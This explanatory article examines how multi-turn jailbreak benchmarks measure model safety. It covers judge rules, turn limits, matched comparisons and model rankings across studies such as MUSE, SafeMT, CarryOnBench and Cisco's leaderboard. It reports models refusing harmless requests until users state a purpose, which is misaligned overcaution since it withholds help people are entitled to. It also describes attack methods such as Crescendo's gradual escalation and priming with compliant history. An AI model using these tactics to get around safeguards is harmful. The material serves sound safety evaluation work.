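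The any-turn rule also makes the judge less likely to miss a conversation with several unsafe replies. A judge with a TPR of 80 per cent misses one unsafe reply in five, but if a conversation contains three, it will flag at least one of them 99 per cent of the time, again assuming independent errors. The rule therefore catches more of the conversations that failed, but also wrongly fails more of those that didn't. Scoring only the final reply, or the whole transcript once, avoids both effects because the judge gives one verdict per conversation, though that verdict can still be wrong.

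### How much the judge and the budget matter

*MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) measured both effects on five published conversational attack methods, using 159 harmful goals from HarmBench. Each method has its own judge and rules for retries and restarts. Zhang and colleagues first ran every method with its usual settings and up to 50 exchanges with the tested model. They then limited all five to 10 exchanges, with no restarts and at most three retries per turn. For both setups, they also calculated a stricter success rate, which counts an attack as successful only if three different judges agree.

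The table gives the success rates against GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model.

| Method | Own judge, up to 50 exchanges (%) | Own judge, 10 exchanges (%) | Three judges, up to 50 exchanges (%) | Three judges, 10 exchanges (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoA | 92.5 | 80.5 | 49.1 | 44.7 |
| XTeaming | 87.9 | 71.7 | 72.6 | 59.8 |
| FITD | 86.8 | 79.3 | 17.6 | 17.6 |
| Crescendo | 74.2 | 79.3 | 64.8 | 67.3 |
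| ActorBreaker | 64.8 | 30.8 | 43.4 | 19.5 |

FITD's rate fell by 69 points under the stricter rule, although the conversations were the same. ActorBreaker depended much more on the budget and lost 34 points when it had fewer exchanges. Crescendo moved from fourth place in the first column to first place in the last. Its small rise with a lower budget is probably due to chance.

The stricter rates may be too low, because requiring all three judges to agree can only lower a success rate, and a single judge that wrongly rejects a success removes it from the count. But the comparison shows that two published success rates can differ by tens of percentage points even if the tested model behaved identically.

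Zhang and colleagues also repeated whole attacks. After enough repeats, Crescendo's one general strategy, with random variation in the wording, did about as well as a list of different strategies from XTeaming. A success rate for conversations therefore needs to be reported with the number of fresh starts, as with single requests.

Fixed software checks still leave some of the same choices to the tester. *Adaptive Adversaries* reports 108 successful attacks in 945 runs under its main checks. When Jain and colleagues searched more of each reply for forbidden information, they counted 152. The success rate rose from 7.9 to 15.2 per cent against Opus, but only from 9.5 to 10.8 per cent against GPT-5.4, so the broader checks made GPT-5.4 look like the safer of the two models instead of Opus. In some of the additional successes, the model had only repeated text supplied by the attacker.

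### Partial answers and turn limits in MUSE

*MUSE* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents a testing platform that separates full from partial compliance. A reply counts as partial compliance if it gives harmful information that is incomplete but still usable. The judge labels each reply, and a run ends at the first full compliance or after ten turns. The run's result is the most harmful label any reply received, so this is another form of the any-turn rule.

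The current version of the study uses 200 harmful goals and six models. When the goals were sent once as plain text, the models refused 92 to 99 per cent of the time, depending on the model. The table shows the results for three methods of attack.

| Method | How it works | Full compliance (%) | Full or partial compliance (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | Writes a new single request each time, with no conversation history | 74.8 | 92.9 |
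| Crescendo | Escalates gradually within a conversation | 28.5 | 72.6 |
| Violent Durian | Applies pressure within a conversation from the start | 27.5 | 36.2 |

The Crescendo and Violent Durian attacks succeed about equally often if only full compliance counts, but Crescendo succeeds twice as often if partial compliance counts too. Neither rule is always right, because an incomplete answer may be harmless on one topic and dangerous on another.

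PAIR sends single requests, but it did far better than either method that used a conversation. It has up to ten attempts and rewrites each one using the judge's feedback. These repeated, adapted attempts were enough to defeat the models without any dialogue history. The first version of the study found a similar jump from single requests to all three methods, and Wang and colleagues attributed the successes to the "qualitatively different pressure of multi-turn interaction", although PAIR does not use multi-turn interaction.

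The choice of judge can also change the count substantially. In the first version of the study, Crescendo obtained full compliance in 90 to 98 per cent of runs on every model, compared with 28.5 per cent overall in the current version. Between versions, Wang and colleagues replaced the judge, GPT-4o, with GPT-5.2. On a sample of 190 replies, GPT-4o labelled 12.1 per cent as full compliance and GPT-5.2 labelled 4.7 per cent. If those rates applied to each of ten independent turns, 72 per cent of conversations would fail with GPT-4o as the judge and 38 per cent with GPT-5.2. The current version also has more goals and a newer Claude model, so the judge may not explain the whole drop.

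A check of the first version against human labels missed this problem. One person relabelled 100 runs, agreed with GPT-4o on 93 per cent of them, and found no sign that it inflated the success rate. GPT-5.2 still labels too many replies as full compliance. In a later check, it gave that label to 94 per cent of the replies that people had labelled full compliance, but people agreed with only 58 per cent of its full-compliance labels. Each such label ends a run, so some of the successes in the table probably come from replies that a person would have called partial compliance.

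Replies seem to be harder to label in attacks than in plain single requests. Wang and colleagues compared GPT-5.2's labels with those of WildGuard, an openly available safety classifier. The two agreed on 98.3 per cent of 1,175 replies to single requests, but on only 62.1 per cent of 290 replies from the longer attacks. Agreement was higher on single requests partly because nearly all of them ended in clear refusals, which are easy to label. WildGuard also treats partial compliance as harmful, and agreement on the attack replies rose to 77.9 per cent when GPT-5.2's partial verdicts were counted as harmful too.

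The turn limit lowers the count more for some methods than for others. In the first version, Violent Durian had 70 per cent of its successes within three turns. PAIR's success rate rose steeply until turn four and levelled off by turn eight, while Crescendo's kept rising through all ten turns. A benchmark with a limit of three turns would have counted most of Violent Durian's successes and missed many of Crescendo's.

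A stricter judge can make successful attacks take longer, because a run continues after replies that a more lenient judge would have accepted. Successful Crescendo runs averaged 2.5 to 4.2 turns, depending on the model, in the first version and 5.8 to 7.0 in the current one. These averages leave out runs that reached the limit without success, some of which might have succeeded with more turns. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, the success rate was still rising after 15 rounds, so Jain and colleagues would probably have found more failures with a higher limit. Testers can make results with different limits easier to compare by publishing the cumulative success rate after each turn.

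## Does the same request get a different answer inside a conversation?

A different judge, a higher turn limit or simply more replies can make conversations look more dangerous than single requests, even if the model behaves the same way in both. To find out whether the conversation itself changes the answer, a tester needs a matched comparison, which uses the same harmful goals in both forms and keeps everything else as equal as possible. That includes:

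- the model and its settings
- the judge, and the point at which a reply counts as unsafe
- the number of chances the model has to fail
- the facts the model has received by the time it writes the scored reply
- the way the testers chose the items

Wording is the hardest thing to keep the same, because a message that relies on earlier turns, like the shopkeeper's fourth message, has to be reworded to make sense on its own. If the model refuses one version and not the other, the cause could be the wording or the conversation.

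### The same goals, alone and in conversation

Three studies from 2025 and 2026 used the same goals in both forms, and all three found more failures in conversation.

*SafeMT* collected 2,000 harmful queries, each with an image, and used language models to turn every query into four dialogues, with two, four, six and eight turns. It tested 17 models that accept images. *CompanionSafe* had a simulated user talk to ten models in 1,300 cases, each with its own user, companion character and scenario. Every case had four separate dialogues, with one, three, five and seven turns. The table gives the average attack success rate across the models in each study.

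| Turns | *SafeMT*, 17 models (%) | *CompanionSafe*, 10 models (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.0 | 9.8 |
| 2 | 33.2 | |
| 3 | | 19.7 |
| 4 | 43.7 | |
| 5 | | 25.1 |
| 6 | 44.7 | |
| 7 | | 28.1 |
| 8 | 49.1 | |

Every model in both studies did worse in the longest dialogues than with one turn, but the gap varied a lot. On *SafeMT*, GPT-4o's failure rate rose from 15.4 to 50.8 per cent, while that of LLaVA-NeXT-7B, an open model, rose less, from 41.4 to 54.2 per cent. On *CompanionSafe*, the rate rose from 1.2 to 5.4 per cent for GPT-5.6 Luna, a recent OpenAI model, and from 23.0 to 57.9 per cent for Qwen3-32B.

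Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) present 10,389 attack conversations of two to six turns in *MultiBreak*, covering 2,665 harmful goals. They compared conversations of each length with single requests that had the same goals. The conversations succeeded more often, and the gap grew with the number of turns. For the five kinds of harm where single requests succeeded least often, six-turn conversations did better by up to 44.8 percentage points. That figure probably exaggerates the gap, because the five kinds were chosen for their low single-request rates, and some of those rates will have been low partly by chance.

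### More replies or riskier replies?

The rise in *CompanionSafe* could come mostly from extra chances to fail. The judge counts a dialogue as a failure if any turn fails, so a seven-turn dialogue gives the model seven chances, and the simulated user is instructed to keep pressing when the companion deflects. The last column below shows the failure rate we would expect if every turn were an independent repeat of the first. To calculate it, we apply the formula from the previous section, 1 − (1 − p)^T, to each model's one-turn rate and average the ten results.

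| Turns | Measured average (%) | Average if each turn were an independent repeat (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.8 | 9.8 |
| 3 | 19.7 | 24.8 |
| 5 | 25.1 | 35.7 |
| 7 | 28.1 | 43.7 |

At seven turns, nine of the ten models failed less often than this calculation predicts. The exception is MiniMax-M3, which had a measured failure rate of 18.5 per cent and a predicted rate of 17.0 per cent.

Conversation may still have an effect. Repeated attempts at the same case tend to give correlated results, so they would add fewer failures than independent attempts would. A tester can't calculate how many fewer from the published rates, but could find out by sending each opening message seven times, each in a fresh session. Without that control, the results show that longer dialogues fail more often, but not that a reply at turn seven is riskier than a reply at turn one.

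The researchers found that only 16.4 per cent of the failed seven-turn dialogues first went wrong at the first reply, and 43.6 per cent did so after the third turn. These figures probably make the failures look later than they were. If 28.1 per cent of all seven-turn dialogues failed, then about 4.6 per cent failed at the first reply, compared with 9.8 per cent of one-turn dialogues. The simulated user's published instructions don't mention the length of the dialogue, so the opening messages should have been about equally difficult. A more likely explanation for the gap is that the judge sometimes cited a blatant later reply as evidence and left out a milder early one.

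The overall failure rate also depends on the simulated user. In a trial on 130 cases with three of the tested models, it ranged from 5.1 per cent with the weakest of four simulated users to 18.7 per cent with the one used in the main test. Some of the harms are specific to companions. GPT-5.6 Luna had an average failure rate of 27 per cent on "infidelity", which includes a romantic companion declaring love for someone else, but close to zero on several more familiar kinds of harm.

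### Attack wording and the choice of items

*SafeMT* largely avoids the problem of extra chances, because it records one result for each goal at each length. But its single query is a plain harmful request, while its dialogues use known attack techniques such as role play and gradual changes of topic. The earlier replies in the dialogues come from three commercial models rather than the tested model, and the researchers edited dialogues that contained refusals, so the history shows an assistant that has cooperated so far. The jump from 19.0 to 33.2 per cent at two turns could therefore come from the attack technique, the cooperative history or the second turn.

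Comparing the dialogues with each other removes some of this uncertainty, since they all use the same techniques and editing. The rate still rises by 16 points between two and eight turns, but a longer dialogue gives its writer more room to use the technique well. A fairer test of the conversation's effect would also include single requests that use the same techniques.

Two other choices affect the size of the gap. From older datasets, the researchers kept the queries that three smaller models had "intercepted", which seems to mean refused. Two of those models are also among the 17 tested, so their single-query rates are probably too low. The judge also counts some financial, legal and health advice as unsafe if it lacks a disclaimer. Every model exceeded 65 per cent on financial advice, but many of those responses may have only lacked a warning rather than helped with something harmful.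 For satire, however, the success rate fell in conversation, which the researchers attribute to models refusing once they detected bias or discrimination.

The comparison by Song and colleagues has a larger selection problem, because it compares conversations that had already proved effective with single requests that hadn't. The team trained language models to write the conversations and kept only those that succeeded in at least 75 per cent of their trials across several models and judges. They rewrote many borderline conversations to get them over that threshold. The single requests came from a different program, and the paper describes no such filter for them.

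A smaller test in the same paper is more informative. Song and colleagues took 50 harmful requests that were unlike the ones in their collection and had the trained writers turn them into conversations. These are the success rates on three small open models:

| Model | Original single requests (%) | Conversations of 2–6 turns (%) | Conversations of 7–10 turns (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 14.0 | 16.8 | 17.8 |
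| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.0 | 20.8 | 14.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 8.0 | 14.8 | 16.8 |

The conversations still did better in every row, but by 3 to 13 points instead of up to 45. Even this advantage is uncertain. A rate of 8 per cent on 50 requests is four successes, with a Wilson interval of about 3 to 19 per cent. Only one of the six conversation rates, the 20.8 per cent for Llama, is outside the interval for the same model's single requests. Longer conversations weren't consistently better, since Llama's rate fell after six turns. The wording also still differs, because the single requests were plain and the conversations were written as attacks.

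The judges add more uncertainty. On the full benchmark, one judge counted 83.3 per cent of the DeepSeek model's conversations as successes, and another counted 26.6 per cent. When people labelled a sample of that model's results, they agreed with the first judge 77 per cent of the time and with the second only 13 per cent. But the first judge also flagged 60 per cent of the replies that people considered harmless. Using the same judge for single requests and conversations doesn't solve this if the judge makes different mistakes on short and long exchanges.

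### Separating the wording from the turns

Ha and colleagues (2025) found that, for several models, harmful conversations condensed into one message succeeded at least as often as the originals. For those models, the content of the messages seems to have mattered more than their delivery over several turns.

*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, from 2025, describes a control that can measure the two effects separately. It comes from research on ability, not safety. The researchers took complete instructions from existing tests and split each into short pieces that together contain the same information. One example is a school problem about a boy making snowballs. He can make 20 an hour, two melt every 15 minutes, and he wants 60. The researchers gave models each instruction in three forms:

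1. the original instruction, in one message
2. the pieces, joined as a list in one message
3. the pieces, spread over several turns

The original and the joined list differ in wording, but both arrive in one message. The joined list and the conversation have nearly the same wording, apart from small changes that make the pieces fit the dialogue, but differ in delivery. A model that does well on the original and the list but badly in the conversation is therefore having trouble with the turns, not the rewording. For a safety test, let F, C and S be the unsafe rates on the full request, the combined list and the spread-out conversation. The total gap then has two parts:

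S − F = (C − F) + (S − C)

The first bracket is the effect of the wording and the second is the effect of the turns. Suppose a model fails on 5 per cent of full requests, 20 per cent of lists and 25 per cent of conversations. Researchers who tested only full requests and conversations would find a gap of 20 percentage points and might attribute all of it to the turns, although 15 of those points came from the wording.

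The original study tested 15 models on six kinds of task. Average performance was 90 per cent when models got the whole instruction at the start and 65 per cent when they got it in pieces over several turns. Performance fell even in conversations of two turns. The models' best attempts got slightly worse, but most of the loss came from a much wider gap between their best and worst attempts at the same task. Models tended to answer before they had all the facts and then rely on those answers. A model that answers the snowball problem before it learns about the melting will say three hours instead of the correct five.

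The researchers scored every attempted answer and ended the conversation at the first correct one. Models therefore had more chances to succeed in a conversation than with a single message, but still did worse, which makes the result stronger. In a safety test, more replies would mean more chances to fail, so a tester using the same control would need to score only the last reply or allow the same number of attempts for each form.

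The order of the pieces would also need to change. In the ability tests, the first piece always gives the overall aim, but the shopkeeper gives hers last. A test that opened with her aim would measure whether a model keeps refusing as details arrive, not whether it notices where a harmless-looking conversation is going. For the kettle conversation, a tester could join her four messages into one list, in their original order, and compare the model's reply to the list with its reply at turn four.

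A test on DailySafe came close to this control by merging each conversation into one message, and the average share of safe results hardly changed. But the users in DailySafe want nothing harmful, and merging removed each model's own earlier replies. The result might be different for an attack that depends on getting the model to cooperate early.

### Why the history might matter

Any gap that remains after these controls must be related to the conversation history. One explanation is that each message looks harmless on its own, so the model never detects the harmful goal. *SafeMT* addressed this by training a small model to read a dialogue and infer the harmful query behind it, then giving the tested models that query along with a relevant safety rule. Safety improved clearly for every model except the two LLaVA-NeXT models.

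That result fits the idea that models miss a hidden purpose but respond to it once someone spells it out. It also fits the simpler idea that any fresh reminder about safety helps. Giving the models the rule without the query would show which matters more. The reminder also made some models too ready to refuse, especially two from the Llama family. The paired conversations in DailySafe showed that capable models don't always miss facts spread over a conversation.

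The same researchers suggest that models "forget" their safety rules as a conversation goes on, because attacks succeeded less often when the harmful intent appeared early. But that could also be because the model had more time to detect the intent. Gradual forgetting should also make the success rate rise fairly steadily, but the average rate rose by 14 points at two turns and by only 1 point between four and six.

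Earlier compliance is a better-supported explanation. If the text a model has to continue already contains several helpful replies, another helpful reply is a natural continuation. *SafeMT* reports that models were more likely to respond harmfully after describing a sensitive image in their own words. It also cites earlier work at Anthropic, which found that harmful replies increased rapidly once a prompt contained enough examples of an assistant complying. That work involved no real conversation, so the examples themselves must have had an effect.

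Two of three Claude models handled Anthropic's prefilled conversations worse than ordinary ones, and models in the ability tests relied on their own early answers. Both findings also suggest that earlier turns can change a model's answer to the same request.

Jain and colleagues gave tested models access to earlier attempts and found that history can also protect a model. These findings are compatible if the effect depends on what the history contains. A model might be more likely to cooperate if it has already done so, and more careful if the history shows suspicious attempts. A tester could check this by keeping the user messages fixed and replacing one earlier reply with a refusal.

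The third common explanation is that developers did most safety training on single requests. The evidence is indirect. In *SafeMT*, three sizes of Google's Gemma 3 had the largest increases from one turn to two, at 24 to 27 points. The similar increases suggest a cause in the models' shared training, though the results don't identify it.

Further evidence comes from Song and colleagues, who tested two defences that other researchers had designed against attacks in conversation. On Llama 3.1 8B, the attack success rate fell from 62.1 per cent to 18.1 per cent with one defence and 24.0 per cent with the other, so defences can correct at least part of the weakness. But a defence that makes a model refuse more requests of every kind would also lower the rate, so the same defences need testing on single requests and on harmless conversations.

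Safety classifiers, which detect harmful replies, also benefit from training on conversations. *CompanionSafe* trained one on simulated dialogues cut off at the first unsafe reply. This raised its score from 20.2 to 68.3 on a scale from 0 to 100 that combines missed harms, false alarms and errors in naming the type of harm. The score rose less on two sets of real companion chats, from 17.3 to 19.1 on one and from 23.3 to 41.5 on the other, so some of what the classifier learned was probably specific to the simulated dialogues.

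A developer could test the training explanation directly by training two copies of one model, the first to refuse harmful single requests and the second to refuse the same goals in conversation. If the gap between single requests and conversations shrank only in the second copy, a lack of conversations in training would be a good explanation for the gap.

All of this evidence comes from what models write. Measuring a model's internal activity could help distinguish the explanations. Suppose a model produces a recognisable internal signal when it refuses a single request. If the signal is missing when the same request arrives at turn eight, the model may not have recognised the harm. If the signal is present but the model complies, the earlier turns may have weakened the signal's effect on the reply.

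### When the refused request was harmless

A conversation can also correct a wrongful refusal. *Useless but Safe?* (Zheng, Morgan and colleagues, 2026) presents CarryOnBench, which tests whether models become more helpful after a user explains their harmless purpose. Its 398 queries all look harmful but have a harmless purpose. In one, the user asks how to impersonate a public figure on social media, and later explains that the question is for a course in social media marketing.

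For each query, the researchers made a checklist of the harmless information that the user needs, with an average of 18 items. A model's score is the share of the items it provides. They tested 14 models in four situations:

| Situation | Average score (%) | Lowest model (%) | Highest model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reply, purpose not stated | 24.2 | 10.5 | 37.6 |
| One reply, purpose stated with the query | 53.2 | 25.2 | 72.1 |
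| Whole conversation, purpose never explained | 35.2 | 15.3 | 49.6 |
| Whole conversation, purpose explained in a later message | 60.4 | 37.0 | 75.2 |

The first two rows show that models withheld information they could have given, since stating the purpose more than doubled the average score. Explaining the purpose later in a conversation worked as well or slightly better, with 13 of the 14 models scoring higher than when they had it at the start. Zheng and colleagues take this as a sign that context built up over a conversation helps a model more than an explanation given all at once.

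A simpler explanation is the scoring. A conversation's score counts every checklist item that appears in any of its replies, and the conversations have four replies on average. (The researchers describe them as having 4 to 12 turns, but they count each message as a turn.) Four replies can cover more of the checklist than one, even if none of them is better than the single reply. Several of the 13 models scored less than three points higher in conversations than in single replies, and the extra space alone might explain that difference.

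Comparing the last two rows avoids this problem, because both sets of conversations have the same mix of lengths. Explaining the purpose raised the average score by about 25 points. This is strong evidence that models respond to the content of an explanation, not just to the user continuing to talk.

Zheng and colleagues also compared the types of follow-up message by measuring how far the reply to each type was above or below the model's own average.

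| Follow-up message | Difference in the reply's score (points) |
|---|---|
| Explains the purpose | +16.4 |
| Repeats the request with the purpose included | +14.9 |
| Moves to a related harmless topic | +8.6 |
| Objects to the refusal or rewords the request, with nothing new | −7.1 |
| Pauses to think | −14.9 |
| Acknowledges the reply | −16.1 |

Giving the model a reason was therefore more useful than arguing with it. The researchers suggest that models become suspicious of users who pause, but a user who writes "I see, okay" isn't asking for anything, so a reply with little new information may be appropriate.

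The extra help came with more harmful content. A separate judge scored each reply for harm from 1 to 5, and a conversation violated the safety standard if any reply scored at least 4. On average, 13.5 per cent of first replies violated the standard, compared with 42.2 per cent of conversations in which the user explained the purpose. The increase ranged from 4.3 percentage points for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 55.6 for Qwen3-Next-80B. Some of the increase comes from having more replies, because the worst one determines the result. The average harm score of the worst reply rose by about 1.5 points when the user explained the purpose, but also by about 0.7 when the user didn't.

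A firm refusal at the start made little difference to how harmful the conversation eventually became. When the user explained the purpose, conversations ended with average harm scores between 3.0 and 3.3, whether the model had first refused, helped partly or helped almost fully. The researchers gave every user in this benchmark a harmless purpose that people had checked. The violations still matter, because someone with a harmful purpose could give the same explanation, and a deployed model couldn't verify it. A large rise in violations isn't inevitable, though. Claude Haiku 4.5's score for useful information rose by 30 points, and its violation rate by only 4.

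## Do the two forms rank models in the same order?

Studies that rank models on both single requests and conversations find only partial agreement between the two rankings, and a few models rank very differently on each. This matters to a company choosing between chat models, which may care less about the exact unsafe rates than about which model has the lowest. Single requests alone would be enough for that choice if conversations raised every model's rate but kept the models in the same order.

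Researchers usually measure agreement with Spearman's rank correlation, written ρ. They rank the n models on each form, find the difference d between each model's two ranks, and calculate

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

Identical orders give a ρ of 1, reversed orders give −1, and unrelated orders give a value near 0.

*Raising the Bar for Chinese Adolescent LLM Safety* (2026) reports a correlation of ρ = 0.73 between models' average scores on its benchmark's single requests and conversations. InternLM2.5-20B came first on single requests and third in conversation. GLM-4-32B rose from sixth to first, and DeepSeek-V2-Lite fell from third to eighth. A shortlist of the top three models on single requests would have left out the best model in conversation and included the one that came eighth.

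### Cisco's 15 models

Cisco's paired study, published in May 2026, covers 15 closed models (models whose weights are not public) from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. Each model received the same 2,006 single requests, all written as attacks. Each also received about 466 attacks in conversation, where the attacker could adapt to the model's replies. The table shows ten of the models, where rank 1 means the lowest attack success rate.

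| Model | ASR on single requests (%) | ASR in conversations (%) | Rank on single requests | Rank in conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19 | 11.16 | 1 | 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74 | 24.68 | 2 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.64 | 16.20 | 3 | 3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.74 | 23.50 | 4 | 4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10 | 73.35 | 5 | 9 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98 | 43.47 | 6 | 8 |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05 | 7.89 | 7 | 1 |
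| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15 | 88.30 | 8 | 10 |
| Nova Lite | 63.61 | 28.87 | 9 | 6 |
| Nova Micro | 64.91 | 30.85 | 10 | 7 |

Cisco's highest single-request figure for any Claude model is for Claude Opus 4.6, and it matches the 3.6 per cent in SiliconANGLE's *Cisco report finds no closed frontier AI model is safe from multi-turn* (2026).

The squared differences in rank add up to 88, so

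ρ = 1 − 6 × 88 ÷ (10 × 99) ≈ 0.47

Ten models make 45 pairs, and the two forms disagree about which model is safer in 15 of them.

The other five models, three Claude models and the Mini and Nano versions of GPT-5.4, all had conversation rates between 12.2 and 13.5 per cent. The three Claude models had single-request rates between 2.19 and 3.64 per cent. For the two GPT models, the single-request rate can be estimated from Cisco's public leaderboard, which gives each model a combined score. According to Sambamoorthy, Chang and Conley's post launching the leaderboard, this score is the average of a model's resistance to single requests and its resistance in conversation, where resistance is 100 minus the attack success rate. Shvartsman, in *Cisco Built an LLM Security Leaderboard*, quotes combined scores of 89.1 for Mini and 88.9 for Nano, which imply that about 9.6 per cent of single requests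 succeeded against each. With these estimates, ρ for all 15 models is about 0.5.

In the table, Nova 2 Lite and Grok 4.1 Fast without reasoning rank in the same order in both forms. They are almost equal on single requests, where a difference of 0.1 points is two requests out of 2,006, but in conversation attacks succeeded 11 times as often against Grok. A buyer who saw only the single-request scores would have had no reason to prefer either model.

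Most of the disagreement about order comes from Amazon's models. Without Nova 2 Lite, ρ rises to 0.68, and without all three Nova models it rises to 0.86. The remaining seven models keep roughly the same order, though the gaps between their rates change. Gemini 3 Pro moves only from fifth to sixth among the seven, but its rate rises from 18 to 73 per cent. A rank correlation doesn't measure such changes, so a high value doesn't mean that one form can replace the other.

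The Nova models are also unusual because their rates are lower in conversations than for single requests. In an earlier study of eight models with public weights, Cisco found conversation rates 2 to 10 times as high as single-request rates.

The two Grok rows are for the same model with reasoning off and on. Turning reasoning on lowered the success rate by about 10 points on single requests and by about 45 points in conversation. Both forms rank the two settings in the same order, but the single-request results don't show how large the effect is in conversation.

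Newer models have come out since the ones in the table. Epoch AI dates GPT-5.5 Pro to April 2026, a month before Cisco published. The table is therefore more useful for comparing the two forms of test than for choosing a model to buy now.

### Could chance explain the changes of order?

Some of the reversals are within the margin of error. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 swap ranks, but their single-request rates differ by only 0.9 points, so a different set of requests could easily have reversed their single-request order.

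Other reversals are too large to be explained by sampling error. In ten of the 15 reversed pairs, the gap exceeds the 95 per cent margin of error in both forms, even if each conversation is counted as a single observation to allow for correlation between its results. Nine of these ten pairs include an Amazon model. In the tenth, Gemini 3 Pro did better on single requests than Grok with reasoning, but much worse in conversation.

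The correlation is less certain than the individual reversals. If the ten models were a random sample of all models, the 95 per cent interval for ρ would be about −0.2 to 0.85. That range includes the 0.73 from the benchmark for Chinese teenagers, so the two studies don't conflict. It also includes zero, so Cisco's ten pairs are too few to show how well the two forms would agree on other models.

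### Different prompts and different units

Cisco gave every model the same single requests, but the conversations are a separate set of attacks that weren't matched to the requests by goal. A model could change rank because one set contains more of the subjects or techniques it handles badly.

The way Cisco chose its prompts could have a similar effect. Its researchers balanced broad coverage with prompts that had high success rates, and deliberately included difficult ones on sensitive subjects such as violence. If those success rates came from tests on models similar to Nova Lite, the prompts would exaggerate Nova Lite's weakness on single requests, as in the earlier made-up example where testers kept only the items that an old model had failed.

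The two rates also use different units, since the conversation rate is a share of attacks rather than of conversations. If an attack is one turn, harmless opening messages lower the rate for every model, which could partly explain why the Nova rates fall. Because the units differ, the size of the change between forms, such as the ninefold increase that Cisco reports for GPT-5.4, has no clear interpretation.

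Counting conversations instead of attacks might change the order of the models. About 52 attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 and 115 against GPT-5.4. If every conversation had the average of 4.8 attacks, Opus 4.5 could have failed in anywhere from 11 to 54 per cent of its conversations, and GPT-5.4 in 25 to 100 per cent. These ranges overlap, so Opus 4.5 could have failed in more conversations than GPT-5.4 did. The same calculation gives at most 38 per cent for Nova 2 Lite and at least 88 per cent for Grok without reasoning, so those two models stay in the same order by either count.

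Label errors are another possible cause. Cisco took the success labels from existing records without rechecking them. An uneven judge could easily reverse the order of two models with similar rates, but only a very inaccurate one could create the gap between Nova 2 Lite and Grok. If those two models were equally safe in conversation, at least 40 per cent of the labels would have to be wrong, on average across the two.

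Filters outside the models may also have affected the results. Cisco tested models without added safeguards, but Sambamoorthy and colleagues warn that some cloud providers apply content filters that testers can't switch off. The leaderboard's scores may therefore reflect both a model and its provider's filter. If such a filter caught more attacks in conversations than in single requests, it would produce a pattern like Amazon's. They don't name the providers, so this is only a possibility.

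Cisco describes its design as "intentionally comparative rather than causal", which fits these limits. The study supports the conclusion that a single-request score is a poor guide to how a model will perform against Cisco's conversational attacks, since models that let through 34 per cent of single requests let through between 8 and 88 per cent of the conversational attacks. It doesn't show that conversation made Gemini 3 Pro less safe or Nova Lite safer, because the prompts and the units also changed.

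For the same reason, Cisco's proposed rule of reviewing any model with a gap of more than 15 points between the forms is fragile. The rule selects eight of the 15 models, but harder single requests would shrink some gaps and widen others without any change in the models.

Cisco has an interest in finding weaknesses because it sells AI Defense, a product that protects AI systems from outside the model. In its post, Cisco argues that companies need such protection because no model is safe on its own. However, it also states most of the study's limits itself.

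Some of Cisco's public claims are broader than the data support. In Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds*, Amy Chang, a co-author of the report, says that single-turn scores describe "scenarios that attackers don't use". But single requests succeeded against Nova Lite and Nova Micro more than twice as often as attacks in conversation, so an attacker who knew this would probably start with single requests. Cisco also writes that the benchmarks behind developers' safety reports measure only single prompts. However, OpenAI reports testing GPT-5.4 in simulated conversations that adapt to the model's replies, though only for mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm.

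### The limits of a combined ranking

The leaderboard averages the two resistance scores with equal weight. Applying its formula to the rates in the study gives 54.3 for Gemini 3 Pro and 53.8 for Nova Lite. Both fall in the leaderboard's "Fair" band, but Nova Lite is much weaker on single requests and Gemini is much weaker in conversation. A company might reasonably choose Gemini for a one-shot tool, such as a form that summarises a document, and Nova Lite for a chat assistant.

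Nova Lite would overtake Gemini if conversations had slightly more weight. Ranking models by the worse of their two scores would suit a buyer who expects attackers to find whichever form a model handles worse. Claude Opus 4.5 would then come first among the ten, and Nova 2 Lite would drop to fifth despite having the best result in conversation.

### Two models that start level

*MultiTurnPSB* (Sheoran and Hao, June 2026) avoids some of the problems in Cisco's study by starting every conversation with the single request. Sheoran and Hao took 466 questions that a patient might ask a medical chatbot and sent each as the first message of a four-turn conversation. Another model then wrote three follow-up messages to push for an unsafe answer. A judge scored every reply from 1 (a refusal) to 5 (a full violation), and scores of 3 or more counted as unsafe.

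Each percentage below is the share of replies at that turn that were unsafe, so the later figures don't rise simply because failures accumulate.

| Tested model | Source of the follow-up messages | Turn 1 (%) | Turn 2 (%) | Turn 3 (%) | Turn 4 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | Written in advance | 34.5 | 50.9 | 60.3 | 58.6 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4o-mini, live | 34.8 | 77.7 | 77.5 | 78.8 |
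| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o-mini, live | 31.8 | 28.3 | 10.5 | 4.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5, live | 32.8 | 49.4 | 27.7 | 33.7 |

The two middle rows use the same opening questions, attacker and judge. The models begin 3 points apart, which could be due to chance. By the fourth turn, GPT-4.1-mini gives unsafe replies 19 times as often as Claude Sonnet 4.5. Even if GPT-4.1-mini's true rate at the first turn was about 9 points higher, the most the margin of error allows, the final gap of 75 points would be far larger. This is better evidence than Cisco's that two models with similar single-request scores can behave very differently in conversation.

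Sheoran and Hao suggest that GPT-4.1-mini treats a longer conversation as a sign that the user is legitimate, while Claude treats persistence as suspicious. Claude openly identified the manipulation in 0.9 per cent of its first replies and 38.8 per cent of its fourth replies. This increase supports their explanation for Claude, though nobody has examined what happens inside either model.

The gap also depends on the attacker. About half of GPT-4o-mini's second messages only restated the request. This was enough to get many unsafe replies from GPT-4.1-mini but may have alerted Claude. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 attacked another copy of itself, the unsafe rate at the second turn was 49.4 per cent, compared with 28.3 per cent when GPT-4o-mini was the attacker. A stronger attacker might therefore have narrowed the gap between the two models.

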